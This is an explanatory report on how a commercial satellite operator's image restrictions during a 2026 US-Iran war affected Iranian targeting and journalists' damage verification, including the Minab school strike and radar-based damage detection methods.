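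The source of those pictures matters for Planet. Hu Bo, who directs a Beijing research group that tracks military movements, told the newsletter Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that the pre-war images came from American and European satellites. Analysts can estimate a satellite's position from an image's contents and the time it was taken, then compare that position with published orbits. A MizarVision representative said only that the company used both Western and Chinese commercial sources.

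The House Select Committee on China had a satellite specialist build a similar simulation for one pre-war picture. The simulation pointed to Airbus, which disputes the committee's account.

A Planet spokesperson said that MizarVision was not a client, and that Planet had verified that none of MizarVision's wartime images came from Planet satellites. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, also reports an earlier claim in Chinese state media that MizarVision had used Planet's images. Both statements may be true, because Planet checked only the wartime images. A person in China who knew MizarVision's platform said it had no real-time access to American sources.

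This history partly supports Planet's worry about "uncontrolled distribution". If Hu is right, Western pictures of American forces were reaching a Chinese company that labelled and published them, although Vantor, for one, says it does not sell to Chinese entities. An operator may not know where its images go after the first sale. A delay helps against such leaks because it applies to every ordinary customer, including any who would pass an image on.

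NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* found no confirmed evidence that Iran used the posts by MizarVision, a Chinese start-up, but noted that Iran later attacked several of the places they showed, including al-Udeid in Qatar. That overlap is weak evidence that Iran relied on the posts, because al-Udeid is one of the best-known American bases in the region and Iranian planners did not need them to find it.

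### Whether Iran used American images

In May CJR reported "no evidence" that Iranian forces had used imagery from any US satellite vendor. It also doubted that they had reason to, given their other sources.

Officials suspected that Iran had used commercial images, which is compatible with this finding because "commercial" covers Chinese and European companies as well as American ones. Every specific accusation that US officials have since made public concerns Chinese images. These accusations confirm the general suspicion but don't show that Planet's images contributed.

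The lack of evidence is hard to interpret for most of the war. Planet was withholding recent images of the Gulf from 6 March, so Iran might not have used them only because it couldn't get them. The first week, from 28 February to 6 March, is more informative because any subscriber could see new pictures within hours. Iran attacked several American sites that week. On the first day a drone struck the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, where large satellite communications terminals were damaged, but those were fixed structures that an old image would have shown. No published evidence links any attack that week to an American company's picture.

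Iran's targeting seems to have improved after Planet's delays began. In the Hudson Institute report *The War Above the War*, Kasapoglu writes that by March Iran was launching less but choosing its targets more carefully, focusing on radars, refuelling planes and communications. He infers that it had foreign satellite images. This inference is weaker for radars than for aircraft, because many radars stand in known places. The refuelling planes at Prince Sultan were damaged in mid-March, and on 27 March Iran reportedly damaged an E-3 radar plane at the same base. The 14-day delay was in force during both attacks, so Iran evidently did not need recent pictures from Planet's public archive to hit parked aircraft.

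They do not show that the delay was useless, since Iran might have hit more with Planet's images as well.

### What losing one source could cost Iran

The satellite image market supports O'Connell's point, relayed by Militarnyi, that foreign competitors quickly offered the same scenes. To Vima, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Dubai seller, Xrtech, that advertises images from more than 130 satellites "with no export license delays" and says it is a partner of a Chinese state-owned operator. Chang Guang has more than 150 satellites of its own, and Chinese state media say they can revisit any location up to 40 times a day, compared with about once a day for Planet's. Even if that figure is inflated, Iran had access to a supplier that could probably photograph a location more often than Planet did.

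Greer, the former Maxar manager, concluded in April that "the Iranians are still getting the data they need". The May sanctions and the reports on the July attack later made his claim more plausible.

Still, O'Connell was describing what sellers offered, which doesn't show that Iranian missile units received the images. Replacement images may arrive later or show less detail, and the supply may stop without warning. TEE-01B is a single satellite and cannot photograph bases in Kuwait and Djibouti at the same time. Chang Guang's customers have to request a location, whereas Planet's daily coverage includes places nobody thought to request. Relying on a foreign company also reveals to that company which places interest Iran, and Iran could lose its supply if Beijing gives in to American pressure.

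Western news reports could also save Iran work. A newspaper that publishes a satellite picture of a damaged base usually has specialists mark what was hit, so an enemy gets the analysis along with the image. According to CJR, The Washington Post later used older Planet images to find ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from the pictures Iran had released. Iran may have known about them and chosen not to show them, or it may have missed them.

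Lamson described the value to Iran of combining images from TEE-01B with Russian images and reports from people watching the bases. By the same logic, losing one source makes the others harder to check and supplement. The restrictions therefore disadvantaged Iran, but less than Planet implied in its notices, because Iran still had recent, sharp pictures of at least some of the bases it attacked.

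On the public evidence, the first two delays probably denied Iran a convenient extra source, chiefly for places its own satellite wasn't imaging. The indefinite withhold probably denied it very little more. Planet may not have been able to judge this at the time, because the Financial Times revealed TEE-01B only in mid-April, after all three restrictions had begun. However, the government experts Planet consulted may have known about the satellite earlier.

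### Evidence that would settle the question

Planet could check which accounts opened images of the attacked bases between 28 February and 6 March, and whether any of those accounts were linked to Iran or to a middleman. These records would not show whether a customer had copied an image and passed it on, or whether an Iranian officer had seen one in a newspaper.

Iranian targeting files would be better evidence if they identified the image used for each strike. The leaked documents on TEE-01B come close, but they cover only one satellite and don't rule out the use of others. Outside analysts could also apply Hu's method to the damage pictures Iran has published to work out which satellites took them.

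American intelligence agencies may already know whether any of the images Iran used in the war's first week came from an American company. Officials linked particular Chinese images to the July attack in Jordan, and the same work on the first week might answer the question. Dadenegar's records would be an obvious place to look, since the State Department said the company used Chinese images for only some of its work and did not say what it used for the rest.

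## What journalists established while the images were current

Journalists' findings from satellite images in the war's first week, before Planet delayed any images, are the best baseline for judging how much the restrictions hindered verification. Their most thorough work was on the school in Minab. Satellite images showed where the missiles had landed and how accurate they were, but journalists needed a video, and then leaks from American officials, to establish who had fired them.

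### The school and the naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood at the edge of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound, in a building that had once been part of the base. Browne and Boxerman reported in the New York Times that images from 2013 showed roads still connecting the building to the rest of the compound (*Analysis Suggests School Was Hit Amid U.S. Strikes on Iranian Naval Base*, 2026).

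Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 public images from the past 25 years and dated the school's separation from the rest of the compound to 2016. Between February and September of that year, an inner wall went up, the school gained its own street entrance, and two watchtowers near it disappeared. By August 2017, the courtyard had football pitch markings. A medical clinic run by the Guard's navy in the same compound got its own walls several years later.

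An analyst who looked carefully at a recent image could therefore have seen that the building was probably a school. All these images were taken before the war, so a delay on new images would not have hidden them.

### What the damage showed

An image taken at 10:23 a.m. on 28 February shows the school intact, according to Human Rights Watch. The first video of the attack appeared on social media at 11:47, so the missile must have struck within those 84 minutes.

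NPR was the first to report on Planet's images of the damage, on 4 March. Its article *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) includes an image taken that day, four days after the strike. An earlier version of the story, by Brumfiel and Hurt, had described its images as low-resolution, but three outside experts agreed that there were strike points on the clinic and other buildings as well as the school. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting" and that almost every building in the compound had damage.

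The New York Times ordered its own image from Planet, also taken on 4 March, and published its analysis two days later. Browne and Boxerman found that six Guard buildings had been hit in addition to the school. Four were in ruins, and two had holes in the middle of their roofs.

This pattern was evidence against the claim, made by some people online, that a stray Iranian missile was to blame. One stray missile could have destroyed the school, but it could not also have hit the middle of several other roofs. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, thought the attackers had most likely mistaken the school for a military building.

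On 7 March Human Rights Watch published a higher count, with at least eight strike points and probably ten buildings directly hit. The count included two burnt buildings because they stood too far from the others for the fire to have spread. The investigations reached different totals, but all describe guided weapons hitting separate buildings across the compound.

### How Bellingcat identified the missile

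None of this showed what kind of weapon had struck. PolitiFact reports that Bellingcat could not tell until 8 March, eight days after the attack, when Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a short video of a missile diving into a building.

Bellingcat's researchers first worked out where the video was filmed by matching its trees, buildings and walls to satellite images. NPR checked the video independently, in a report carried by GBH (2026), and found that the sign at the clinic entrance also matched what was known of the compound. It noted that AI-generated war videos seldom contain such details of an obscure place.

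The researchers compared the footage of the Minab missile with an earlier video of a Tomahawk cruise missile flying over Tehran, and Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the Minab missile as a Tomahawk too. Only the United States had Tomahawks in this war. The Associated Press independently located the Minab footage, and its article *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school* calls it the first evidence of a munition used in the attack.

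However, the video does not show the school being hit. Smoke was already rising from the area around it when the missile came down. Bellingcat's later investigation, *Two Waves of Bombing*, used two more videos released by Iran's foreign ministry to work out the sequence.

One video shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. To find the camera, the researchers traced sightlines. If a water tower in the video stands directly in front of a building, the camera must be on the line through both. A second pair of objects gives another line, and the camera is where the two lines cross. This led them to an electrical substation about 2.5 kilometres away. They used that position to place the fourth explosion in the immediate area of the school, but could not tell whether the missile had hit the school or another damaged building about 100 metres from it.

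The direction of the shadows shows that the ten-missile video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30, and that the Tomahawk video Mehr released was filmed between 13:30 and 14:30. Footage of the smouldering school matched the earlier time. So the Tomahawk in Mehr's video, which made the case famous, probably struck another building in the compound, hours after the school was hit.

Iranian media also showed Tomahawk fragments that they said came from the school. The New York Times matched a contract number on one fragment to a Tomahawk contract, but Bellingcat could not verify where the fragments were found. The public evidence that a Tomahawk hit the school itself was therefore strong but indirect.

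### Who fired, and why

Before the video appeared, the case against the United States relied on geography and official statements. On 4 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed reporters a map of strikes in the war's first 100 hours; the marked area included Minab. He said Israel had mostly been operating farther north. An Israeli spokesman said he knew of no Israeli operation in the area.

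American officials did not confirm that the United States had struck the school. When asked that day, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered, "Not that we know of." Hegseth said that the Pentagon was investigating. President Trump blamed Iran and suggested on 9 March that it might have Tomahawks. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that no American official offered evidence for that suggestion.

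Eleven days after the strike, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) also cites two officials for the conclusion that American forces were responsible.

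*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a fuller account of the unreleased inquiry that Bloomberg published in September. Investigators blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. One analyst had noticed the changes to the building in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Under pressure to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, some staff expected Maven, an AI targeting system built by Palantir, to catch inconsistencies in the file, but it did not.

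These findings point to a mistake. Satellite images alone could not have established that, because they can show that a school was recognisable but not whether the officers who chose the target had looked. The distinction also matters legally. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the UN report was not credible.

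The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, CNN reported in an article carried by Egypt Independent. Hegseth's advisers planned in mid-October to keep the report closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Trump had said in late June that he did not think "it was us".

### The number of dead

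Iranian health officials and state media gave the widely quoted toll of about 175 in the first week. Airwars produced a better-documented count after its researchers spent months matching names to public records. They identified 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the full toll between 157 and 168, as Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156. It included 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although much of the press called the place a girls' school.

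Satellite images contributed little to these figures. Planet's pictures of the local cemetery show workers preparing ground on 1 March and rows of new graves by 4 March. They support the reports of a mass burial, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm that every grave was for someone killed at the school.

### Port Shuaiba

An Iranian drone hit an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba, a civilian port in Kuwait, just after nine on the morning of Sunday 1 March. A Planet satellite photographed the burning building that morning, and CNN published the image on Monday 2 March in a story that also drew on a well-placed source.

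Central Command at first announced three deaths without saying where they happened. It raised the toll to six on Monday afternoon, and on Tuesday the Pentagon confirmed that a drone had struck Port Shuaiba. CNN had reported the location about a day earlier.

The image showed a building on fire in an industrial port and a column of dark smoke. In *No warning, no siren*, somebody familiar with the attack told Britzky that the soldiers had died there, that the building was a triple-wide trailer and that no siren had sounded. The image alone did not establish these details, but it gave readers a reason to believe an anonymous account. An American official later confirmed to the Associated Press that a similar image, taken on the Monday, showed the right place.

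The source also disputed Hegseth's description of the centre as "fortified". Concrete barriers surrounded it, but nothing protected it from above. The Associated Press's *U.S. soldiers killed in Iranian drone strike on operations center* (2026) quotes the husband of one of the dead, who said the army had dispersed soldiers to such places because it feared an attack on the main base.

### The damage to American bases

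The New York Times had less help from insiders when it surveyed American sites around the Gulf. On 3 March, Lum, Willis and Mellen reported in *Iran strikes U.S. military communication infrastructure in the Middle East* that attacks between 28 February and 2 March had damaged at least seven of these sites. The images were taken from 1 to 3 March, and the report appeared within one to three days of each attack.

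Комарова's *Iran Strikes at Least Seven American Satellite Communication Facilities* retells the survey site by site. At the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, a video showed a drone hitting one of the domes that protect large antennas, and a satellite image from the next day showed that a second dome was gone. At Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, at least three domes were damaged or destroyed by Sunday morning. At Ali Al Salem, another Kuwaiti base, Sunday's image showed six damaged structures, and Tuesday's showed that Iran had attacked the same area again.

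The reporters were careful not to overstate what the damaged buildings contained. Near Al Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates, they found damage beside the probable site of a missile-tracking radar but could not tell whether the radar had survived. They described the damaged structures as part of "or near" communication and radar systems, but the headline of Комарова's retelling omits "or near".

Because Central Command declined to comment and Gulf governments were detaining people over images of Iranian attacks, satellite images were almost the only way for outsiders to check several of these sites. The images also meant that Iran could use this survey for battle damage assessment, which gave Planet more reason to worry about this kind of journalism than any other.

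AFP did a similar analysis and confirmed damage from 12 Iranian strikes. The Times of Israel's *At least 25 Iranian attacks have targeted US sites in Middle East* reports that AFP's latest image was from 5 March, the day before the first restriction. Later counts, which found far more damage, had to use other sources.

### What a 14-day delay would have changed

The table gives the real dates and, in the last column, when the images would have appeared if Planet had imposed a 14-day delay on the whole region from the first day of the war. The last column is based on the assumption that every image was Planet's, which overstates the effect of a delay because some probably came from other suppliers.

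| Report | Event | Image | Published | Days from event to publication | Image available under a 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, NPR | 28 February | 4 March | 4 March | 4 | 18 March |
| Minab, Browne and Boxerman | 28 February | 4 March | 6 March | 6 | 18 March |
| Port Shuaiba, Britzky | 1 March | 1 March | 2 March | 1 | 15 March |
| US bases, Lum and colleagues | 28 February to 2 March | 1 to 3 March | 3 March | 1 to 3 | 15 to 17 March |

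We can only infer what the public would have known in the meantime. In the Minab case, the Tomahawk video and the leaked military finding would have come out before the images of the damage. Bellingcat could still have worked out where the video was filmed, because the walls and trees appear in older pictures. Planet was also not the only possible supplier, since the Washington Post's graphic of the attack used Vantor imagery, according to Storybench's *Satellite companies block journalists’ access to images from the Iran War*.

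The delay would have done the most harm between 4 and 8 March, when the pattern of damage was the best public evidence against the stray-missile theory. Strick is probably right that the attack would have remained a contested claim during those days. But the first report on the damage images came on the fourth day, after the 24 to 72 hours he considers decisive. After 11 March the missing images would have mattered much less, unless the early coverage helped persuade officials to talk, and nobody has shown whether it did.

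CNN might have published its source's account of Port Shuaiba without a picture, and the Pentagon confirmed the location a day later anyway. The delay would mainly have made outsiders wait another two weeks to see the destroyed building.

A delay would have affected the survey of American bases most. Reporters could have described the drone strike in Bahrain from video, but for several other sites they had no comparable footage and no official willing to speak. The images would still have reached them in mid-March, showing the damage day by day, but for two weeks the public would have had little way of knowing how much Iran had hit.

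## How investigators worked without current images, and what they missed

After Planet restricted its images, investigators used free pictures from public satellites, images bought from foreign companies, Planet's older archive and images Iran published to advertise its strikes. With these they could usually confirm that a large building had burned or collapsed, but they had much more trouble with small damage, moving equipment and events from the previous few days.

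### Free images from Sentinel-2

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images that anyone can download. Each pixel is 10 metres across at best, so a 40-metre refuelling plane spans four pixels, compared with about 100 in an image from one of Planet's Pelican satellites.

Sentinel-2 shows smoke, scorched ground and big holes in the roofs of large buildings. At al-Udeid in Qatar, for example, it recorded a large black patch on the white roof of a warehouse. Its satellites also record infrared light, in which fires and burnt ground stand out.

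Newsrooms got good results when the subject was large enough. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show how Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, CJR reports, and Bloomberg used them to spot tankers that were probably loading near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. On 8 May Reuters identified a suspected oil spill near Kharg that covered dozens of square kilometres. But details like the holes in roofs that helped reporters recognise guided weapons at Minab are only a few metres wide, smaller than a pixel in a Copernicus image.

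### How radar reveals damage

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and measure the strength of the echo, called backscatter. A standing house returns a strong echo because the pulse bounces off both the ground and the wall, back towards the satellite. If the house collapses, the rubble scatters the pulse in many directions and the echo usually weakens. But a large flat roof reflects the pulse away like a mirror while intact, and sends more of it back once broken.

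In April Bellingcat released a free tool that looks for such changes across Iran and the Gulf. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* explains that the tool uses a year of pre-war echoes to establish a normal range for each 10-metre pixel, then checks whether the wartime echoes consistently fall outside it. Ollie Ballinger, who later made the New York Times video criticising the restrictions, wrote the algorithm.

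It uses a t-value, which is the change in the average echo divided by the uncertainty in that change due to ordinary variation. Suppose a pixel averaged −8 decibels over 30 pre-war images and −11 over five wartime ones, with a standard deviation of 1 decibel in both periods. The t-value is 3 ÷ √(1/30 + 1/5), or about 6.2. With that many images, a t-value above about 2.7 is significant at the 99% level, so this pixel probably changed.

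If the pixel instead covers part of an airport where planes and vehicles come and go, the standard deviation might be 4 decibels. The same change would then give a t-value of 1.6, and the tool would not flag it. Accounting for normal variation in this way prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the method less sensitive at airfields, which both sides attacked repeatedly.

The satellites view each place from two directions and record two kinds of echo, so every pixel has four t-values. The method keeps the largest. This helps it detect damage visible from only one side, but it also makes false detections more likely, because any of the four values can be large by chance.

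### False alarms and missed buildings

*Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024), which introduced the method, tests it on 633,199 buildings in 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq, where UN analysts had marked the damaged buildings by hand. Weighted by building area, the method found 73% of the damage the analysts had marked, but only 40% of what it flagged matched their markings.

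Half of the false alarms were within 31 metres of a damaged building. Some may have been real damage that the UN analysts missed, and others may have come from scattered rubble or a pixel that covered parts of two buildings. An investigator can tolerate such errors when choosing which neighbourhood to examine, but not when claiming that a particular house was hit.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the results where damage is rare. In Raqqa, Syria, where fighting had damaged 45% of buildings, 64% of the method's flags were correct. In Kharkiv, Ukraine, where less than 1% of buildings were damaged, 25% were correct. Most of Tehran was not bombed, so it was closer to Kharkiv. A single flagged building there, with no other evidence of a strike, was more likely to be intact than damaged.

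Bellingcat says Ballinger has since tested the method on more than two million buildings in 30 cities. The area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.87, compared with 0.78 in the earlier test. At 0.87, a randomly chosen damaged building would score higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one 87% of the time. But the measure does not reflect how rare damage is, so the problem in Tehran remains. Bellingcat advises users to check every result against other images or video with a confirmed location.

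*An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent test in Ukraine in which Ballinger's method caught 76% of the damaged locations and the paper's own radar model caught 85%. The radar model missed some small buildings and wrongly marked farm fields as damaged.

About a quarter of the buildings in Ballinger's 2024 test were smaller than one pixel. Bellingcat also warns that its tool does not readily show drone damage to the side of a high-rise, although it did show a burnt fuel tank at the port of Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates. Iran relied heavily on drones with small warheads, so the tool probably missed much of the damage in Gulf cities.

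Radar was also slow. Bellingcat's map gets new data once or twice a week. According to *Iran’s Endangered Urban Heritage*, by the archaeological monitoring project EAMENA, each Sentinel-1 satellite returns to the same position over Iran only every 12 days, though a second satellite halves the wait in the west. The project reduced noise by taking the median of three successive images. That median changes only when at least two of the images have changed, so a strike on Tehran would appear on the second pass after it, 12 to 24 days later on any one orbital track. This is about as long as Planet's 14-day delay.

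EAMENA found around ten patches of probable severe damage in Tehran's historic centre. Its results for the centres of Isfahan, Kermanshah and Sanandaj were unclear, because traffic, new checkpoints or newly installed military equipment could have produced the same signals.

### Counting damaged buildings in Iran

Jamon Van Den Hoek, who leads the Conflict Ecology lab at Oregon State University, used a different radar technique. It compares the phase of the returning wave, meaning its position in its cycle, rather than the strength of the echo. Because the waves are only 5.6 centimetres long, the technique can detect very small shifts. According to Ballinger's paper, which promotes the rival method, it also produces many false alarms and enlarges each pixel from 10 metres to 40.

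The lab published a first map of strikes across Iran in March. The Jerusalem Post reports that the lab compared radar data from 28 February, before the attacks began, with data from 2 and 10 March. An ordinary Planet subscriber had to wait until 24 March for an image taken on 10 March. Free radar could therefore give a rough national picture sooner than Planet's delayed archive.

By 17 April the lab had finished a nationwide assessment of damage up to the ceasefire, according to Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026). It found at least 7,645 damaged or destroyed buildings in Iran, including 60 educational and 12 health facilities. L'Orient Today's *US-Israeli strikes in Iran* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis of the data that places 2,816 of the buildings in Tehran. Bloomberg linked about 32% of the Tehran buildings to military activity, 25% to industry and 21% to civilian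 use. Most of the rest were commercial.

Iranian figures are far higher. Tehran's city government said more than 39,000 homes had severe damage. The Iranian Red Crescent counted 125,630 damaged civilian units nationwide, including 46,623 homes in Tehran, according to *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

Part of the gap arises because the city counted homes rather than buildings, and one block may contain dozens of flats. But 21% of 2,816 is only about 590 buildings, which would need to average 66 severely damaged homes each to match the city's total. Flats above shops would lower that average, but probably not by enough. Either the radar missed many damaged homes, the city's figure is too high, or both. Planet's images could have helped identify collapsed roofs, but cracked walls and broken windows are hard to see from above.

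Dezeen's *Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon* reports that the lab also found damage to 2,154 of the roughly 2.5 million buildings it monitored in Lebanon between 28 February and 4 April.

### Bought images and smoke plumes

Investigators could still buy high-resolution images outside the United States. They used Airbus and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany that offered images from a range of operators. *Satellite images reveal Iran war damage*, an Associated Press report from the second half of March carried by the Daily Pioneer, had no dated Planet image later than 6 March, but it included an Airbus image from 15 March of Al Dhafra air base in the United Arab Emirates. The Airbus image showed that fire had shredded one hangar and that the roof of the next was damaged, but it could not show what had been inside.

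Buying images works best for a place investigators already want to see. One set of new high-resolution images covering all of Ukraine from Maxar, now Vantor, would have cost $13.9 million at 2024 prices, according to *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*. Iran is nearly three times as large, so the same coverage would cost about $38 million at that rate. No newsroom could use Airbus to search the whole country for strikes that nobody had reported.

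Known industrial sites were easier to investigate. In New Lines Magazine's *The Flares Go Dark*, investigators used satellite images, geolocated video and 3D reconstruction to show how Israeli strikes had disrupted steel plants. The plants were tied to 5% of Iran's gross domestic product and 1.2 million jobs.

Chris Osieck and his colleagues used weather satellites for another New Lines investigation, into Israeli strikes on Tehran's oil depots. Europe's Meteosat satellites stay above fixed points on the equator and photograph the same side of the Earth many times an hour. Their images are much too coarse to show a fuel tank, but they can show the plume from burning oil, which can be many kilometres long. An investigator can estimate where a fire is and when it began by following the plume back through successive images and allowing for the wind.

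CJR reports that Osieck's team modelled the smoke and wind with data from Meteosat, the European satellite Sentinel-3 and NASA's Worldview service. They combined this with geolocated social media footage, and the magazine bought Airbus images when it needed more detail. Investigators cannot identify the weapon or who fired it from smoke alone, and plumes from neighbouring depots may merge.

### Checking Iran's pictures of American bases

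The most detailed public count of damage to American bases started with sharp satellite images that news agencies close to the Iranian state had been posting since the war began. The agencies said the images showed sites that Iran had hit. Washington Post reporters collected 128 of them and confirmed that each showed the place named in its caption. They then compared the damage with Sentinel-2 images and with Planet's sharper ones, which were generally available only up to 8 March.

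The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), which carries the Post's investigation, reports that 109 images passed this check. The reporters excluded the other 19 because the comparison with Sentinel-2 was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images.

Investigators using images taken up to 14 April counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites. More than half of the damage was at the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait. The count included barracks, hangars, fuel stores and Patriot air defence equipment. Sam Lair and William Goodhind, an investigator with the research project Contested Ground, checked the analysis.

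Earlier reports had already found damage at 14 or 16 sites, so the Post mainly added detail about what Iran had hit inside each base. Its count of damaged structures is a minimum. The reporters counted only one structure where they had no high-resolution image of their own, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. They also left out sites that American allies operated.

The count is weaker evidence of how often Iran missed. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian images, saw "no random craters indicating misses" and concluded that the attacks had been precise. But Iran chose which images to publish and had little reason to include its failures. A complete set of recent Planet images would have been a fairer test, although it might not have shown misses that landed outside the bases or in the sea. A military spokesperson disputed the experts' description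 of the damage as extensive but gave no details.

The Post published its findings on 6 May, three weeks after the date of its newest image and more than two months after the first attacks. In the war's first week, the New York Times published its survey of damaged bases within three days of each strike. The Post's project was much larger, so the restrictions do not explain the whole difference in speed. Still, Post reporter Evan Hill told CJR that newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and given the team full confidence that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

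BBC Verify combined older Planet images with images from other international providers and confirmed damage at 20 American military sites, Samaa TV reports. Some analysts thought the true number might be as high as 28. In June, while Planet was still withholding images indefinitely, the same team reported damage at more than 50 Iranian military facilities, including air and naval bases and Revolutionary Guard headquarters. It also found signs of repair work during the ceasefire, according to *BBC* (2026), a summary by Taiwan's Central News Agency.

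### What the restrictions cost reporters

Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat told GIJN that a two-week delay slowed verification and made it harder to establish facts "while events are still developing". He was less worried about working out where a video was filmed, because investigators can still match it to terrain and buildings in older satellite images. They need a current image to see what has changed.

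An American aircraft went down over Iran at the beginning of April. Pictures of debris and an empty ejection seat appeared on pro-Iranian Telegram channels, followed by videos of search aircraft flying low over mountains in the south-west. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, tried to find out whether the pictures and videos were real. He could use old satellite images to help identify the mountains, but he needed a new one to look for wreckage on the ground. Planet's 14-day delay was in force when the plane went down, and the company began withholding images indefinitely the next day.

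An NPR report carried by The Public's Radio describes that case. Experts told NPR that efforts to limit information had partly worked and had made their jobs harder. Jeffrey Lewis said that checking videos was "a lot harder" without recent satellite images to compare them with. But Godin said he was still very busy. Videos continued to appear on Telegram, and a photograph of the wrecked E-3 radar plane in Saudi Arabia got out despite local censorship.

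Planet's delays were only part of the difficulty. Investigators normally check satellite images and local footage against each other, and footage was also scarce. Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout, so far fewer people could post videos from inside the country. Qatar said in early March that it had arrested more than 300 people for filming or spreading "misleading" information, and police in Abu Dhabi reported 375 arrests.

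Reporters told CJR that with normal access they would have written about weapons, the positions of forces and damage to American assets that had received little or no coverage. Logan Williams of Bellingcat said that Planet's frequent images had helped his team find new subjects and track ships that hide or falsify their positions while smuggling stolen grain. The substitutes were poorly suited to either task. A Sentinel-1 satellite that returns every 12 days will usually miss a ship's stop in port, and investigators would not order an Airbus image of a place they had no reason to suspect.

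### Effects on aid work

Aid organisations need to know where people have lost their homes and which areas are too damaged to return to. Conflict Ecology planned to send its radar results to humanitarian groups as well as journalists, so those groups still had some idea where the destruction was. But radar is best for narrowing a search, and someone planning repairs or shelter for a particular street would normally check a sharp image next.

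In a radio interview on 11 March, published as *OSU researchers work to track damage in Iran with satellite imaging* (Hernandez, 2026), Van Den Hoek warned that people "trying to provide relief on the ground" would lose access along with the media. Planet had just announced the longer delay, and he said the consequences were not yet known. When Planet withheld images in April, humanitarian organisations were among those who raised concerns, according to a BBC article summarised in UNN's *Satellite imagery provider restricted access to Iran images under US pressure*. Neither account identifies an aid operation that failed or started late because of the restrictions. The risk was real, since few aid groups can afford to replace a daily supply of sharp images, but harm to aid work is much less well documented than harm to journalism.

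### What the archive showed in July

CJR observed in May that investigators might not know what they were missing until the images came back. When Planet reopened much of its archive in early July, BBC journalists examined the Isfahan and Bushehr areas. Ukrinform's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026) summarises what they found.

Around the coastal city of Bushehr, the images showed destroyed aircraft, sunken ships, and damage to hangars, piers, shipyards and missile launch sites. In some areas that online maps label as military, almost every building was in ruins. Runways had craters, including at Bushehr's international airport, and Iran had already filled some of them. An image taken in July would not have shown the filled craters clearly, if at all.

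In Isfahan, more than 60 structures at a military base in the south of the city were destroyed or badly damaged. About ten more were hit at another base near the town of Baharestan. At the Shekari 8 air base, the damaged buildings included an ammunition store, according to the defence intelligence company Janes.

Israel National News places the 60 damaged facilities at Shekari 8 instead. Ukrinform describes the air base and the southern base separately and reports different damage at each, so Israel National News has probably merged the two.

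The accounts also disagree about what "nearly 800" refers to. Ukrinform says that Planet restored access to images of almost 800 places in Iran, whereas Israel National News says the images revealed destruction at nearly 800 military sites. Ukrinform's version is more plausible, because Planet would know how many places it had reopened, while the BBC's analysis concentrated on two areas and could not have established damage at 800 sites. The difference between this figure and BBC Verify's June count of more than 50 damaged facilities is therefore not good evidence that another 750 had gone unnoticed.

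Verified videos had already shown that the United States and Israel had struck the places the BBC examined. The archive mainly showed what they had hit there and how badly. That was a substantial gain, because in a count of sites, a base with one burnt hangar and a base with 60 ruined buildings each count as one. Bellingcat's radar tool had already detected damage at a large Revolutionary Guard compound near Isfahan in April, but it could not reliably count the damaged buildings.

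Jeremy Binnie, a Middle East specialist at Janes, said the damage was consistent with American and Israeli accounts of a broad campaign against Iran's forces and "the infrastructure behind them". In this case, the withheld images largely supported the official account. But the BBC had chosen two areas with well-known military and nuclear sites and looked mainly at military damage, so its analysis does not rule out more embarrassing findings elsewhere.

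Investigators also needed repeated images to track repairs. CNN found signs of restoration at the Parchin military complex and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but none at the nuclear sites at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

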